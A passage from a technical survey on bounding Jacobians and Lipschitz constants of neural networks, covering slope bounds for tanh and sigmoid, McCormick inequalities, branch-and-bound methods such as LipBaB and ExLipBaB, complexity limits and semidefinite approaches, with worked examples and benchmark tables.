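The remedy is to bound each slope by lines in its pre-activation and continue the back-substitution through the forward graph to x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) derived such lines for tanh and sigmoid in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The slope of either function is a bell-shaped curve in the pre-activation, concave around 0 and convex further out. If the pre-activation's range lies entirely in a convex part, the chord is the upper line and a tangent, for instance at the midpoint, is the lower one. If the range lies entirely in the concave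 part, the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. If the range includes both convex and concave parts, the lines are tangents or chords chosen not to cross the curve.

In the example, both pre-activation ranges lie in the convex part. With tangents at the midpoints, the lower limit on the derivative is

0.151 − 0.277(x − 1.5) − (0.420 − 0.349(x − 1)),

which is smallest at x = 1, where it equals −0.131. The upper limit is 0.041, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.131. This is still twice the true constant but much better than 0.362.

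Software could already bound these slopes indirectly, by writing the slope of tanh as 1 − tanh² and bounding the tanh, then the square. Li and colleagues (2025) report that this gave overly loose bounds in practice, so they derived lines that bound the slope's curve as a whole.

### Products of two varying quantities

With more than one hidden layer, the slope lines have to be combined with the derivative v, which also varies with x. The standard tool is McCormick's inequalities. For v in [L, U] and s in [p, q], the products (U − v)(s − p) and (v − L)(q − s) cannot be negative. Multiplying them out gives two upper bounds:

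vs ≤ pv + Us − pU,

vs ≤ qv + Ls − qL.

Any weighted average of the two inequalities is also valid. For a ReLU slope, p = 0 and q = 1, so the first inequality becomes vs ≤ Us. Replacing s with its upper limit then gives U, which is RecurJac's constant. If L < 0 < U, weights of −L/(U − L) on the first inequality and U/(U − L) on the second cancel s and leave the sloping line of Shi and colleagues. Their line is the average that uses no information about s beyond its range. Other averages keep s, which helps when a good line for s is available.

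In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound the Jacobian by starting from the last layer and multiplying in one earlier layer at a time. Before each multiplication, they express both factors in terms of the same pre-activations, using the linear bounds on the activation function that they already have from bounding the network's output. They then apply McCormick's inequalities with an adjustable weight for each product. This gives each entry of the Jacobian a lower and an upper bound that are linear in x and hold throughout the region. Linear bounds are more useful than constant ones when the next step multiplies the Jacobian by something else that depends on x. Here, that is the motion of a controlled system, which they want to prove can always stay within a safe set.

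This approach retains some of the dependence between layers, but each multiplication needs ranges for both factors and adds error. Li and colleagues (2025) identify the many multiplications as a major obstacle to proving the stability of systems with more variables. Their program, which also splits the region into smaller pieces, took at most four seconds for each of six systems with two variables, but about 21 hours for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables.

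Bounds that are linear in the pre-activation help less for ReLU, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. An upper line that equals 0 at the lower end of the range must be at least 1 at the jump, so it exceeds 1 for positive pre-activations.

### Convolutional layers

For convolutional layers, which are linear, the advantage of the graph form is computational. A graph can treat the convolution as one operation, so the coefficients can be carried back through the backward graph by applying the convolution to them. Programs that accept only ordinary weight matrices must expand the layer into a full matrix.

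The second convolutional layer of one classifier that Shi and colleagues tested on CIFAR photographs has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. The layer has 9,216 weights, but its full matrix would have 25,088 rows and 28,800 columns, or more than 720 million entries, nearly all of them zero. The original RecurJac program could not handle this network, so Shi and colleagues put RecurJac's constants into their own framework for comparison.

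The graph form also handles networks in which a layer's output feeds several later layers. The derivatives from the different paths add up, and addition needs no approximation.

### Dependences that are still lost

For ReLU networks, the method of Shi and colleagues takes only ranges from the forward graph. The back-substitution for the Jacobian ends at the last weight matrix and never reaches x. It can account for one slope occurring in several derivatives, as with t1 and t2 above, but not for slopes in different layers coming from the same input.

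The function

f(x) = relu(−x − relu(x)) on [−1, 1]

shows the effect. (The term −x can pass through the first layer as relu(2 − x) − 2.) The function equals relu(−x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If s is the slope of the inner ReLU and t that of the outer one, the derivative is −t(1 + s). The inner ReLU is on only for positive x and the outer one only for negative x, so away from the kink they are never on together. But their separate ranges are both [0, 1], and the bound is 2. Here, the lines are not to blame, since exact maximization over independent slopes also gives 2. Treating positive and negative x as separate cases would give the correct value.

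The method is also best suited to the ∞-norm, because it directly bounds a sum of absolute values. For other p-norms, one can still use the bounds on the entries of J to compute ‖M‖ₚ as before, but this reintroduces the looseness of entrywise bounds. Shi and colleagues warn that bounds in the 2-norm may be much looser.

### Support in current verifiers

Verified-Intelligence's library *auto_LiRPA* (2020) has supported bounds on Jacobians, Jacobian-vector products, and local Lipschitz constants since November 2022, and it includes an example script for computing them. Its documentation lists the method of Shi and colleagues among the supported algorithms. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses the library for its bounds and adds branch-and-bound.

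A program that can bound an activation function cannot necessarily bound its derivative. The library had linear bounds for tanh and sigmoid by 2021, but according to its release notes, it only added support for them in Jacobian graphs in December 2025, in connection with the work on stabilizing controllers. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN currently attaches a gradient node to each operation in the graph and then bounds the extended graph like any other.

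Other bound propagators may lack this feature. Luna (LeCates and Wu, 2026) can compute pre-activation ranges for ReLU and sigmoid networks, but its list of supported operations includes neither derivatives of activation functions nor products of two varying quantities. A user would have to add both before Luna could bound a Jacobian in this way.

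## Branch-and-bound: splitting the region to tighten the bound

The function relu(−x − relu(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1 on [−1, 1], but letting the two ReLU slopes vary independently in [0, 1] gives a bound of 2. Splitting the region at 0 removes the excess. On [−1, 0] the inner neuron is off, so the derivative is −t, where t is the slope of the outer neuron, and the bound is 1. On [0, 1] the outer neuron is off and the derivative is 0. The bound for the whole region is the larger of the two, which is 1.

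Branch-and-bound repeats this step wherever the bound is largest. The technique dates from 1960 and is standard in integer programming. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several programs for proving properties of a network's output, including Reluplex, are special cases of branch-and-bound. The same method works for bounds on the Jacobian.

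### The loop

1. Bound the Jacobian norm over the whole region and put the region in a pool.
2. Take the piece with the largest bound out of the pool and split it into smaller pieces that together cover it.
3. Bound the Jacobian norm on each new piece.
4. Discard every piece whose bound is no larger than a known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and put the rest in the pool.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the pool is empty, the two bounds are close enough or time has run out.

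The lower bound can come from the Jacobian at any input where no pre-activation is zero, or from a piece on which every neuron's state is fixed. The network is linear on such a piece, so the norm of its Jacobian is the exact Lipschitz constant there.

The largest bound in the pool, or the lower bound if that is larger, is always a sound bound for the whole region, so we can stop at any time. Step 2 picks the piece with the largest bound because splitting any other piece leaves the overall bound unchanged. With interval arithmetic, a new piece never has a larger bound than the piece it came from, because all the ranges shrink or stay the same. With other methods it might, and then the new piece can keep the old bound.

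### Why the largest bound over the pieces is sound

Two inputs x and y may lie in different pieces, and no piece's bound compares them directly. But the straight line between them stays inside the region, and we can cut it into finitely many stretches that each lie in one piece. Suppose stretch j makes up a fraction λ_j of the line and lies in a piece with bound K_j. Along that stretch the output changes by at most K_j λ_j ‖y − x‖. Adding up the stretches gives

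‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σ_j K_j λ_j ‖y − x‖ ≤ (max K_j) ‖y − x‖,

since the fractions add up to 1.

Only the whole region has to be convex. A piece can even consist of separate parts, as sometimes happens when we split on a neuron deep in the network. In the earlier example of a ramp between two flat parts, the flat parts could form a single piece with bound 0. The overall bound would still hold, because the ramp would belong to another piece whose bound also counts.

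### Inputs where a neuron switches

Splitting on a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z separates the inputs with z < 0 from those with z > 0, leaving out the inputs with z = 0. A line that only crosses this boundary has zero length on it, but a line can also run along it. Since kinks never increase the supremum of the Jacobian norm, the bounds for the neighbouring pieces also hold on the boundary, so we don't need a separate piece for it.

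*LipBaB*, an algorithm by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, uses strict inequalities so that a finished piece contains only inputs where the network is differentiable. But linear programming software works with a tolerance and cannot reliably distinguish z < 0 from z ≤ 0. In the earlier example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), both neurons are off only at x = 0. A solver that accepts this point would report a piece with derivative 2, although the true constant is 1. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that, in very rare cases, their program may return too large a value for this reason. The value is still a sound bound.

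One fix is to accept only pieces that have an interior. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a linear program that can test this. The program maximizes the margin by which an input satisfies all of the piece's inequalities. If the largest margin is zero, the piece has no interior.

### The running example

Output-side interval bounds gave 4 for the running example on [−1, 1]. Splitting this interval at x = 0 fixes h3, the only undecided neuron in the first layer, on both halves.

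This doesn't help if we go on multiplying in the same order as before. On [−1, 0] the result is [0, 3] − [0, 3] = [−3, 3], and on [0, 1] it is still [−4, 4]. But a layer whose neurons are all fixed is a linear map, so we can multiply it out exactly before we use any intervals:

| Half | Derivative of y1 | Derivative of y2 | J | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 1 | −1 | t1 − t2, in [−1, 1] | 1 |
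| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new bound is max(1, 0) = 1. The derivative of f is 1 at x = −0.25, so no smaller bound is possible and the search can stop without splitting [−1, 0] at −0.5, where y1 and y2 change sign.

The cut has to be in the right place. If we split at 0.5 instead, h3 remains undecided on [−1, 0.5] and the output-side bound there is still 4. Halving the interval puts the cut at the kink only because the region is symmetric about 0.

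### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

We can split the region by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs for which an undecided neuron is on from those for which it is off.

Splitting an input is simple, because both halves of a box are nonempty boxes, and it works for any activation function. The narrower input range can tighten the pre-activation ranges in every layer. But splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image once would produce 2^784 (about 10^236) boxes, and a single pixel usually has little influence on any neuron.

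Splitting the input region into boxes also works poorly when a kink runs diagonally. In the earlier example, max(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) for positive x2, the entrywise bound in the ∞-norm is 2 on any box that crosses the line x1 = x2, however small the box is. Some box always crosses the line, so splitting inputs never brings the bound down to the true constant, 1. Splitting the first neuron does so in one step, because the gradient is (1, 0) where x1 > x2 and (0, 1) where x1 < x2.

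For a piecewise linear network, splitting neurons also terminates. Each split fixes at least one more neuron, and once all of them are fixed, the network is linear on that piece.

Bunel and colleagues compared splitting inputs with splitting neurons for proofs about outputs. One test used 188 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Their best input-splitting method settled 98.4% of the properties with a limit of one hour per property. Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 79.3% with a limit of two hours. Most of that gap came from other differences, such as the input-splitting method's tighter bounds and better rule for choosing which input to split. When they used the same bounds and a simple rule for each kind of split, the results were close. They recommend splitting neurons in convolutional networks with image inputs,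 because choosing which input to split takes longer when there are more inputs, and the inputs are only a small share of the possible places to split in a large network.

A neuron split can also narrow the input ranges. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), turn each split into a linear inequality on the inputs and use it to shrink the box. For example, if the inputs lie in [0, 1] and the split requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, neither input can exceed 0.5. A simple formula gives the new limits without a solver. On one set of control problems, this and a related technique cut the number of pieces by up to 96%. Zhou and colleagues bound outputs, but tighter pre-activation ranges should also help bound the Jacobian, since they can fix more slopes.

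### LipBaB

LipBaB combines neuron splits with interval bounds on the Jacobian, and gives the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network if it finishes. It works for any p-norm, while an earlier exact method, the integer program of Jordan and Dimakis, is for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm.

It starts with pre-activation ranges from symbolic propagation, which writes each pre-activation as a linear expression in the inputs until it reaches an undecided neuron. It then introduces a new variable for that neuron's output, which may take any value from 0 to the neuron's upper limit. In the running example, h3 becomes a variable v in [0, 1], so y1 = x + 0.5 − v lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. That range is narrower than the [−3.5, 3.5] from plain intervals but wider than the [−0.5, 0.5] from linear bounds, which account for v being small when x is small.

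LipBaB bounds the Jacobian by multiplying interval matrices, starting from the input side, and then takes the norm of the matrix formed by the largest absolute value in each entry's interval. For a finished piece, it takes the norm of the actual Jacobian, including signs, so the looseness of entrywise bounds is gone when the search ends, even in the 2-norm.

To split a piece, LipBaB picks an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. Every neuron in the earlier layers is already decided, so the chosen neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input on that piece, and the split cuts the piece along a flat surface. Every piece remains a convex polytope, and LipBaB can use a linear program to check whether it is empty.

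After each split, LipBaB goes through the remaining undecided neurons in order and checks whether the new inequality fixes their signs. It stops at the first neuron that can still be either on or off and splits on it next, so both resulting subregions contain some input. If the original region contains p linear pieces, the search therefore creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems, counting the original region.

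In the running example, p is 3 and LipBaB needs all five subproblems. Its upper bound is 1 from the start because input-side order is exact here, but its lower bound comes only from finished pieces. The first finished piece is [0, 1], where the derivative is 0. LipBaB has to split [−1, 0] at −0.5 before it reaches a piece with slope 1 or −1.

Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on four small classifiers. The largest had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and 3 outputs. With each input between 0 and 0.1, the results in the ∞-norm were:

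| Stopping point | Bound | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any split | 272.4 | 0.2 |
| Bound at most 2 times the lower bound | 63.0 | 18.9 |
| Bound at most 1.5 times the lower bound | 55.3 | 23.9 |
| Exact | 39.1 | 60.0 |

The first bound is seven times too large. Splitting the region removes most of the excess in the first third of the running time, then removes the rest more slowly as the number of pieces grows.

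### Splitting neurons over linear bounds

Shi and colleagues run the same loop with their linear bounds on the Jacobian. In each round they take a batch of the pieces with the largest bounds, split one neuron in each, and bound all the new pieces together.

They choose the neuron by estimating how much its slope product loosens the bound. If the derivative v of the output with respect to the neuron's output lies in [L, U], with L < 0 < U, the vertical gap between the lower and upper lines for vs grows or shrinks steadily from −L at one end to U at the other. The area between the lines is therefore

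½(U − L)².

Fixing the neuron removes this gap. A neuron's score is the area multiplied by the coefficient of its slope product in the bound on the norm. For example, a derivative in [−1, 1] gives an area of 2, so with a coefficient of 3 the score is 6. Branch-and-bound splits the neuron with the highest score.

The formula is only a rough guide. When v has a known sign, the true area is ½|U² − L²|, which is larger than the formula gives. In the last hidden layer the derivatives are constants, so L = U and every neuron scores 0, even though splitting one may well tighten the bound.

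A split replaces the neuron's range [l, u] with [l, −ε] in one piece and [ε, u] in the other, where ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁹. This makes the program treat the slope as fixed in each piece. The bounds still cover inputs whose pre-activation lies between −ε and ε, although neither range includes them, because the slope there is 0 or 1 (or an average of the two, at the kink) and the other neurons keep the ranges they had before the split.

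Keeping those ranges saves time but limits how much the splits can tighten the bound. In relu(−x − relu(x)), the outer neuron must be off when the inner one is on, but fixing the inner neuron as on doesn't update the outer one's range. The next split creates a piece in which both are on, with a bound of 2. No input belongs to that piece, but the method as published has no step to detect this. If run to the end, it would find the maximum over independent slopes, which can be larger than the true constant. LipBaB's linear program would reject the empty piece.

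The alternative is to recompute the pre-activation ranges after every split, as in the calculation that opened this section. Bunel and colleagues found this well worth the time on their small networks. With the same splitting rule and the same kind of relaxation, recomputing the ranges solved many more problems than keeping the old ones. On large networks, a full update with a linear-programming solver would take too long, so they use bounds that are faster to compute.

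Shi and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for splitting. The first two networks below have 16 inputs, and the MNIST figures are averages over 100 images:

| Network | Linear bounds, no splits | Linear bounds with splits | LipBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer | 17.45 | 16.30 | 30.59 |
| 3 layers, 128 neurons per hidden layer | 35.66 | 28.69 | 73.71 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 688 | 397 | 948 |
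| MNIST, convolutional | 5,473 | 5,459 | no result |

After a minute of splitting, LipBaB's bounds are still looser than linear bounds without splitting. On the network with 128 neurons per layer, LipBaB's bound is above the norm product of 49.39. Tight bounds matter more than many splits here, because a method that starts far above the true constant must fix a large share of the neurons before it gets close.

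On the convolutional network, splitting lowered the bound by only 0.3%. Computing the first bound takes about 8 seconds, which leaves time for few rounds of splitting, and each split settles the state of only one of many neurons. On the network with 64 neurons per layer, the run ended after 13.6 seconds, presumably because the worst pieces had no neurons left to split. Even so, the bound of 16.30 may be above the true constant, for the reason just given.

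### ExLipBaB

Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends LipBaB to every network built from continuous piecewise linear functions. A ReLU has two linear cases, but other activation functions can have more, and a case can involve several neurons. Sorting k numbers has k! cases, one for each order, and max-pooling over k numbers has k cases, one for each number that may be the largest. ExLipBaB splits a piece into these cases directly, without rewriting the function with additional ReLUs. Each split settles one neuron, along with any others that belong to the same case.

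The slope matrices are no longer diagonal. For a sorted pair, the matrix is

(1, 0; 0, 1) or (0, 1; 1, 0).

If the order is undecided, each of the four entries can be 0 or 1, so every entry of the interval matrix is [0, 1]. This interval matrix includes the matrix of four ones, which has norm 2, although the two matrices that can actually occur both have norm 1. Each undecided sorting layer can therefore loosen the first bound by a factor of 2, in addition to the usual losses.

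Splittgerber also computes a lower bound at the start, from the Jacobians at a sample of inputs. In a test on a small ReLU network, a sample of five million points gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the true constant of 1.74. Discarding pieces whose bounds fell below this value made the pool much smaller but, as expected, didn't change the number of rounds. The algorithm always splits the piece with the largest bound, so a piece whose bound is below the true constant never reaches the front of the queue, and discarding it early saves memory but no splits. A lower bound shortens the search only if the two bounds meet early, as they do in the running example, or if an approximate answer is enough.

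(The pseudocode has a small trap. It drops finished pieces from the pool and returns the largest remaining bound as the upper limit, which may then be below the true constant. The larger of the two returned numbers is always safe.)

As a check, Splittgerber recomputed the constants of the four networks in the LipBaB paper and matched them to more than ten decimal places. The new tests used networks trained on tabular data on abalone, wine and bicycle hire. The constants below are global and use the 2-norm. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. The first column lists the number of inputs, the sizes of the hidden layers and the number of outputs.

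| Network | Activation | Bound before splitting | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 8.918 | 4.487 | 358 seconds |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2.4 seconds |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | ReLU | 4.78 | unfinished | over 12 hours |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 seconds |
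| Bicycle hire, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |
| Bicycle hire, 13-20-16-8-3 | MaxMin | 58,484 | unfinished | over 24 hours |

(The second 4.78 may be a copying error, since it would be a strange coincidence for two different networks.)

The number of neurons predicts the running time poorly. With ReLU, the bicycle network (44 hidden neurons) took nearly 1,900 times as long as the abalone network (32 hidden neurons). Neither ReLU nor MaxMin was always faster. MaxMin took 17 times as long as ReLU on the abalone data, but a fifteenth as long on the smaller wine network. Splittgerber suggests that the data matter more than the network's size, because a harder task leads to a function with more linear pieces.

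For the unfinished ReLU network, Splittgerber lists 2.62, presumably the upper bound when the run stopped.

### The exponential worst case

The 32 ReLU neurons of the abalone network have 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) on-off combinations, so a 21-second run can have visited only a tiny fraction of them. Most combinations do not occur for any input, and the bounds rule out many of the others in large groups, though this is not guaranteed.

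Froese and colleagues give a limit on the number of linear pieces. With H weight matrices, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, it is of order

n^((H − 1)d).

This grows only polynomially with the width of the network if d and H are fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs and with the depth.

Depth alone is enough to cause the explosion. Let

g(x) = relu(2x) − 2 relu(2x − 1),

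which on [0, 1] climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g k times in a row takes k hidden layers of two neurons each. The result is a zigzag with 2^k straight pieces, all with slope 2^k or −2^k. Suppose we bound the Jacobian with intervals in input-side order. As long as two or more layers are undecided on a piece, its bound is at least three times the true constant, so the loop has to split it. It therefore needs at least 2^(k−1) pieces before the overall bound is exact. For k = 30, a network with one input and 60 neurons requires more than 500 million.

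For this zigzag we can see the answer without searching, but there is no general shortcut. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses g to prove that computing the constant of a deep ReLU network is NP-hard even with a single input. Froese and colleagues show that listing all the linear pieces, which takes time n^((H−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial, is essentially the best possible in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the logical problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. A better splitting rule can save a lot of time on a particular network, but under this assumption no rule can avoid exponential growth on all networks.

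### Smooth activation functions

No finite number of splits makes a tanh or sigmoid neuron linear, so the search never reaches a piece that needs no further splitting. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes the same limit in proofs about a network's outputs, where splitting neurons can settle every case for piecewise linear activation functions but only improves precision for tanh and sigmoid. The search still gives a sound bound whenever it stops.

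Zero is also no longer the obvious place to split. If a tanh neuron has pre-activation in [−1, 2] and we split at 0, the slope can still reach 1 on both sides. If we split at 1, the slope is between 0.42 and 1 on [−1, 1] and between 0.07 and 0.42 on [1, 2].

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a method that splits a neuron's range at the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took 55 seconds for a tanh network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the new bound for each candidate, using linear bounds in the inputs saved from the first pass.

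GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, and its published tests cover network outputs, not Jacobians. On a network with sine activations and 100 neurons per layer, it raised the number of successful proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, the number rose only from 6 to 10. If a pre-activation feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their areas before picking the splitting point. In a Jacobian graph, each pre-activation determines both a neuron's output and its slope, so the same rule could account for both.

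## How tightness and running time change with the network

On [−1, 1], linear bounds gave the true constant of the running example and RecurJac gave twice that. The example has only five neurons, so we can infer little from it about networks with thousands. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on networks ranging from a few dozen hidden neurons to more than 90,000. Exact constants are known only for the smallest of these.

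### Small networks

The small networks have 16 inputs and 10 classes. Shi and colleagues trained them on synthetic data and bounded the constant in the ∞-norm around one input. The radius appears to be 0.1, since the values for 64 neurons match those given for that radius elsewhere in the paper. The integer program of Jordan and Dimakis and LipSDP, a semidefinite method from 2019, each had a limit of 1,000 seconds. For networks with three layers, the bounds were:

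| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| Integer program | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 | 456.89 |
| LipSDP | 21.49 | 27.27 | no result |
| RecurJac | 12.38 | 20.25 | 47.23 |
| Linear bounds | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |

The integer program finished only at 32 neurons, in 16 seconds. At the larger widths it ran out of time and returned the best upper bound it had found, which was looser than the norm product. ExLipBaB's exact runs took seconds on some networks of this size and hours on others.

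LipSDP is at a disadvantage here because it bounds the constant in the 2-norm and over all inputs. To convert its result to the ∞-norm, Shi and colleagues multiply it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 4.

The true constants cannot exceed the earlier bounds with splits, 16.30 at 64 neurons and 28.69 at 128, so we can calculate the minimum error of the other bounds. Linear bounds without splits are 1% too high at 32 neurons, at least 7% at 64 and at least 24% at 128. RecurJac's bounds are 2% too high at 32 neurons, at least 24% at 64 and at least 65% at 128.

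Depth makes a larger difference between the methods. With 32 neurons in each hidden layer, the results were:

| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| Integer program | 15.42 (exact) | 12.32 (exact) | 18,938 |
| LipSDP | 25.88 | 24.57 | 49.00 |
| RecurJac | 15.45 | 13.95 | 195.16 |
| Linear bounds | 16.00 | 13.24 | 35.64 |
| Linear bounds with splits | 15.42 | 12.36 | 30.32 |

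At eight layers, RecurJac's bound is 5.5 times the linear bound and slightly worse than the norm product. Fast-Lip's certified radii had shrunk with depth for much the same reason.

The radius can affect tightness as much as the network does. On the three-layer network with 64 neurons, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the linear bound from 17.45 to 40.34 and RecurJac's from 20.25 to 65.28, putting both above the norm product of 33.02. Splitting reduced the linear bound to 32.70, but the smallest sound bound was LipSDP's 27.27, which holds at every radius. For a region this large, a good global method can give a tighter bound than a local one, even after an unfavourable conversion between norms.

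Running times on networks this small are hard to interpret. RecurJac took about 17 seconds on the three-layer networks but averaged 0.22 seconds per image on a network with 784 inputs, so most of the 17 seconds was probably start-up time.

### Image classifiers

For the image networks, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 test images of each dataset. They do not state the radius. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

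| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Seconds for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 29.8 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95.4 |
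| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137.0 |

The linear bounds are tighter than RecurJac's by a factor of 1.6 on the first network and 28 on the last. On both sets of photographs, the two extra layers widen the gap. The ranking also held when Shi and colleagues retrained each MNIST network from five random starting points. The linear bounds averaged 734 and 4,896, with standard deviations of 64 and 517, while RecurJac's averaged 1,154 and 11,174.

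The linear method took longer on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, probably because it had to bound 200 rows of the Jacobian instead of 10. On the MNIST convolutional network, it was 14 times as fast as the original RecurJac program, which has to expand each convolution into a full matrix.

The layer sizes help explain why a minute of splitting lowered the bound on the first MNIST network to 397 but barely changed the bound on the convolutional one. The first network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, so fixing a few neurons settles a large share of them. The convolutional network has 8,972 hidden neurons, and the few rounds of splitting that fit into a minute settle only a small fraction of them.

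The bound of about one million for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network is 348 times smaller than the norm product but still far too large for most uses. Each score can move by at most 1,049,448 times the size of the change to the input. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the winning class leads the runner-up by 10 points, the bound guarantees that the decision stays the same only for changes below about 0.000005 per pixel. One step of brightness in an 8-bit image is about 800 times larger.

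Nobody knows the exact constant for this network, which could be close to the bound or thousands of times smaller. The norm of the Jacobian at a few sampled inputs would give a lower limit, but Shi and colleagues do not report one.

### Where the looseness comes from

Some of the excess comes from pre-activation ranges that are too wide, which leave neurons undecided when their slopes are fixed. Wider layers make this worse because a worst-case sum over many weights grows faster with width than a typical sum, as with Fast-Lip's intervals. Looseness in one layer's ranges also widens the next layer's, so it grows with depth. A larger radius widens every range.

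A second part comes from lost dependence between slopes and derivatives. The bounds may allow combinations of slopes that no input produces, and they replace each product of a derivative and an undecided slope with lines or constants. We can separate these effects using the four-layer network in the table above. Splitting stopped there after 16 seconds with a bound of 12.36, presumably because the worst piece had no undecided neurons left. The exact constant is 12.32, so impossible combinations of slopes account for 0.04. The lines used for slope products and absolute values account for the 0.88 between 12.36 and the unsplit bound of 13.24, and RecurJac's constants add another 0.71.

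The proportions vary. On the three-layer network with 64 neurons, at radius 0.05, impossible combinations accounted for 0.11 and the lines for 0.18.

The error from the lines grows with the number of undecided neurons. If a neuron's derivative lies in [−r, r], the upper line for its slope product is r/2 too high when the derivative is 0. With n such neurons and weights of size 1/√n, the errors can add up to r√n/2 in one entry of the next partial product, which is 5r for 100 neurons and 50r for 10,000. The next layer starts from these wider ranges, so the error can compound with depth. A larger radius leaves more neurons undecided and more derivatives without a known sign.

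Taking the maximum of each entry before computing the norm adds a third kind of excess. It depends mainly on the number of inputs, since the entries for different inputs can reach their maxima in different parts of the region. Width and depth affect it less directly, by letting the gradient take more distinct values. This excess normally disappears at a small enough radius, and at larger radii linear bounds can avoid some of it by using chords to bound the absolute values.

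### The choice of norm

Entrywise bounds suit the ∞-norm because it depends only on the absolute values of a matrix's entries, but they can be very loose in the 2-norm. Where signs are unknown, interval multiplication effectively replaces a weight matrix W with |W|, the matrix of its entries' absolute values. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent normal random numbers, the 2-norm of |W| is about 13 times that of W. A factor like this can arise at every hidden layer, so interval bounds in the 2-norm can be worse than the norm product.

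Discarding signs in the final Jacobian loosens the bound less. For a matrix with m rows and d columns, it raises the 2-norm by a factor of at most the square root of the smaller of m and d. With 10 classes the factor is at most 3.2, and with one output the norm does not change.

A finished bound can be converted from one norm to the other, but the conversion loosens it. Multiplying a 2-norm constant by √d gives a sound ∞-norm constant, and for a CIFAR photograph, with 3,072 inputs, that factor is 55. Converting an ∞-norm constant to a 2-norm constant takes a factor of √m, but a region that is a ball in the 2-norm must first be enclosed in a box. The corners of the smallest such box are √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, so the converted bound also covers many points outside the ball.

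### A chain of small semidefinite programs

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method by Xu and Sivaranjani, works in the 2-norm from the start and never bounds the entries of the Jacobian. Take two inputs in the region and write Δ for the difference between them in any quantity. If a neuron's slope lies in [α, β], then its output change Δh lies between αΔz and βΔz, where z is its pre-activation, so

(Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≤ 0.

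Semidefinite methods find non-negative weights for which the weighted sum of these inequalities implies ‖Δf‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖², with L as small as possible.

The running example shows how this preserves cancellation. On [−1, 1], h1 and h2 are always on, so Δy1 = Δx − Δh3 and Δy2 = −Δy1. The third neuron's slope lies in [0, 1], which gives Δh3² − Δh3Δx ≤ 0. Adding twice this inequality to Δx² gives

(Δx − Δh3)² + Δh3² ≤ Δx²,

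and therefore |Δy1| ≤ |Δx|. Now let a and b be the changes in relu(y1) and relu(y2). Their inequalities are a² − aΔy1 ≤ 0 and b² + bΔy1 ≤ 0. Adding twice each of them to Δy1² gives

(Δy1 − a + b)² + (a + b)² ≤ Δy1².

Since Δf = a + b, this proves |Δf| ≤ |Δx|. The Lipschitz bound is 1, which is the true constant, even though the slopes of y1 and y2 were never fixed.

LipSDP puts the inequalities for all layers into one large matrix. Xu and Sivaranjani instead go through the layers one at a time, passing on a matrix M that satisfies

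ΔhᵀMΔh ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

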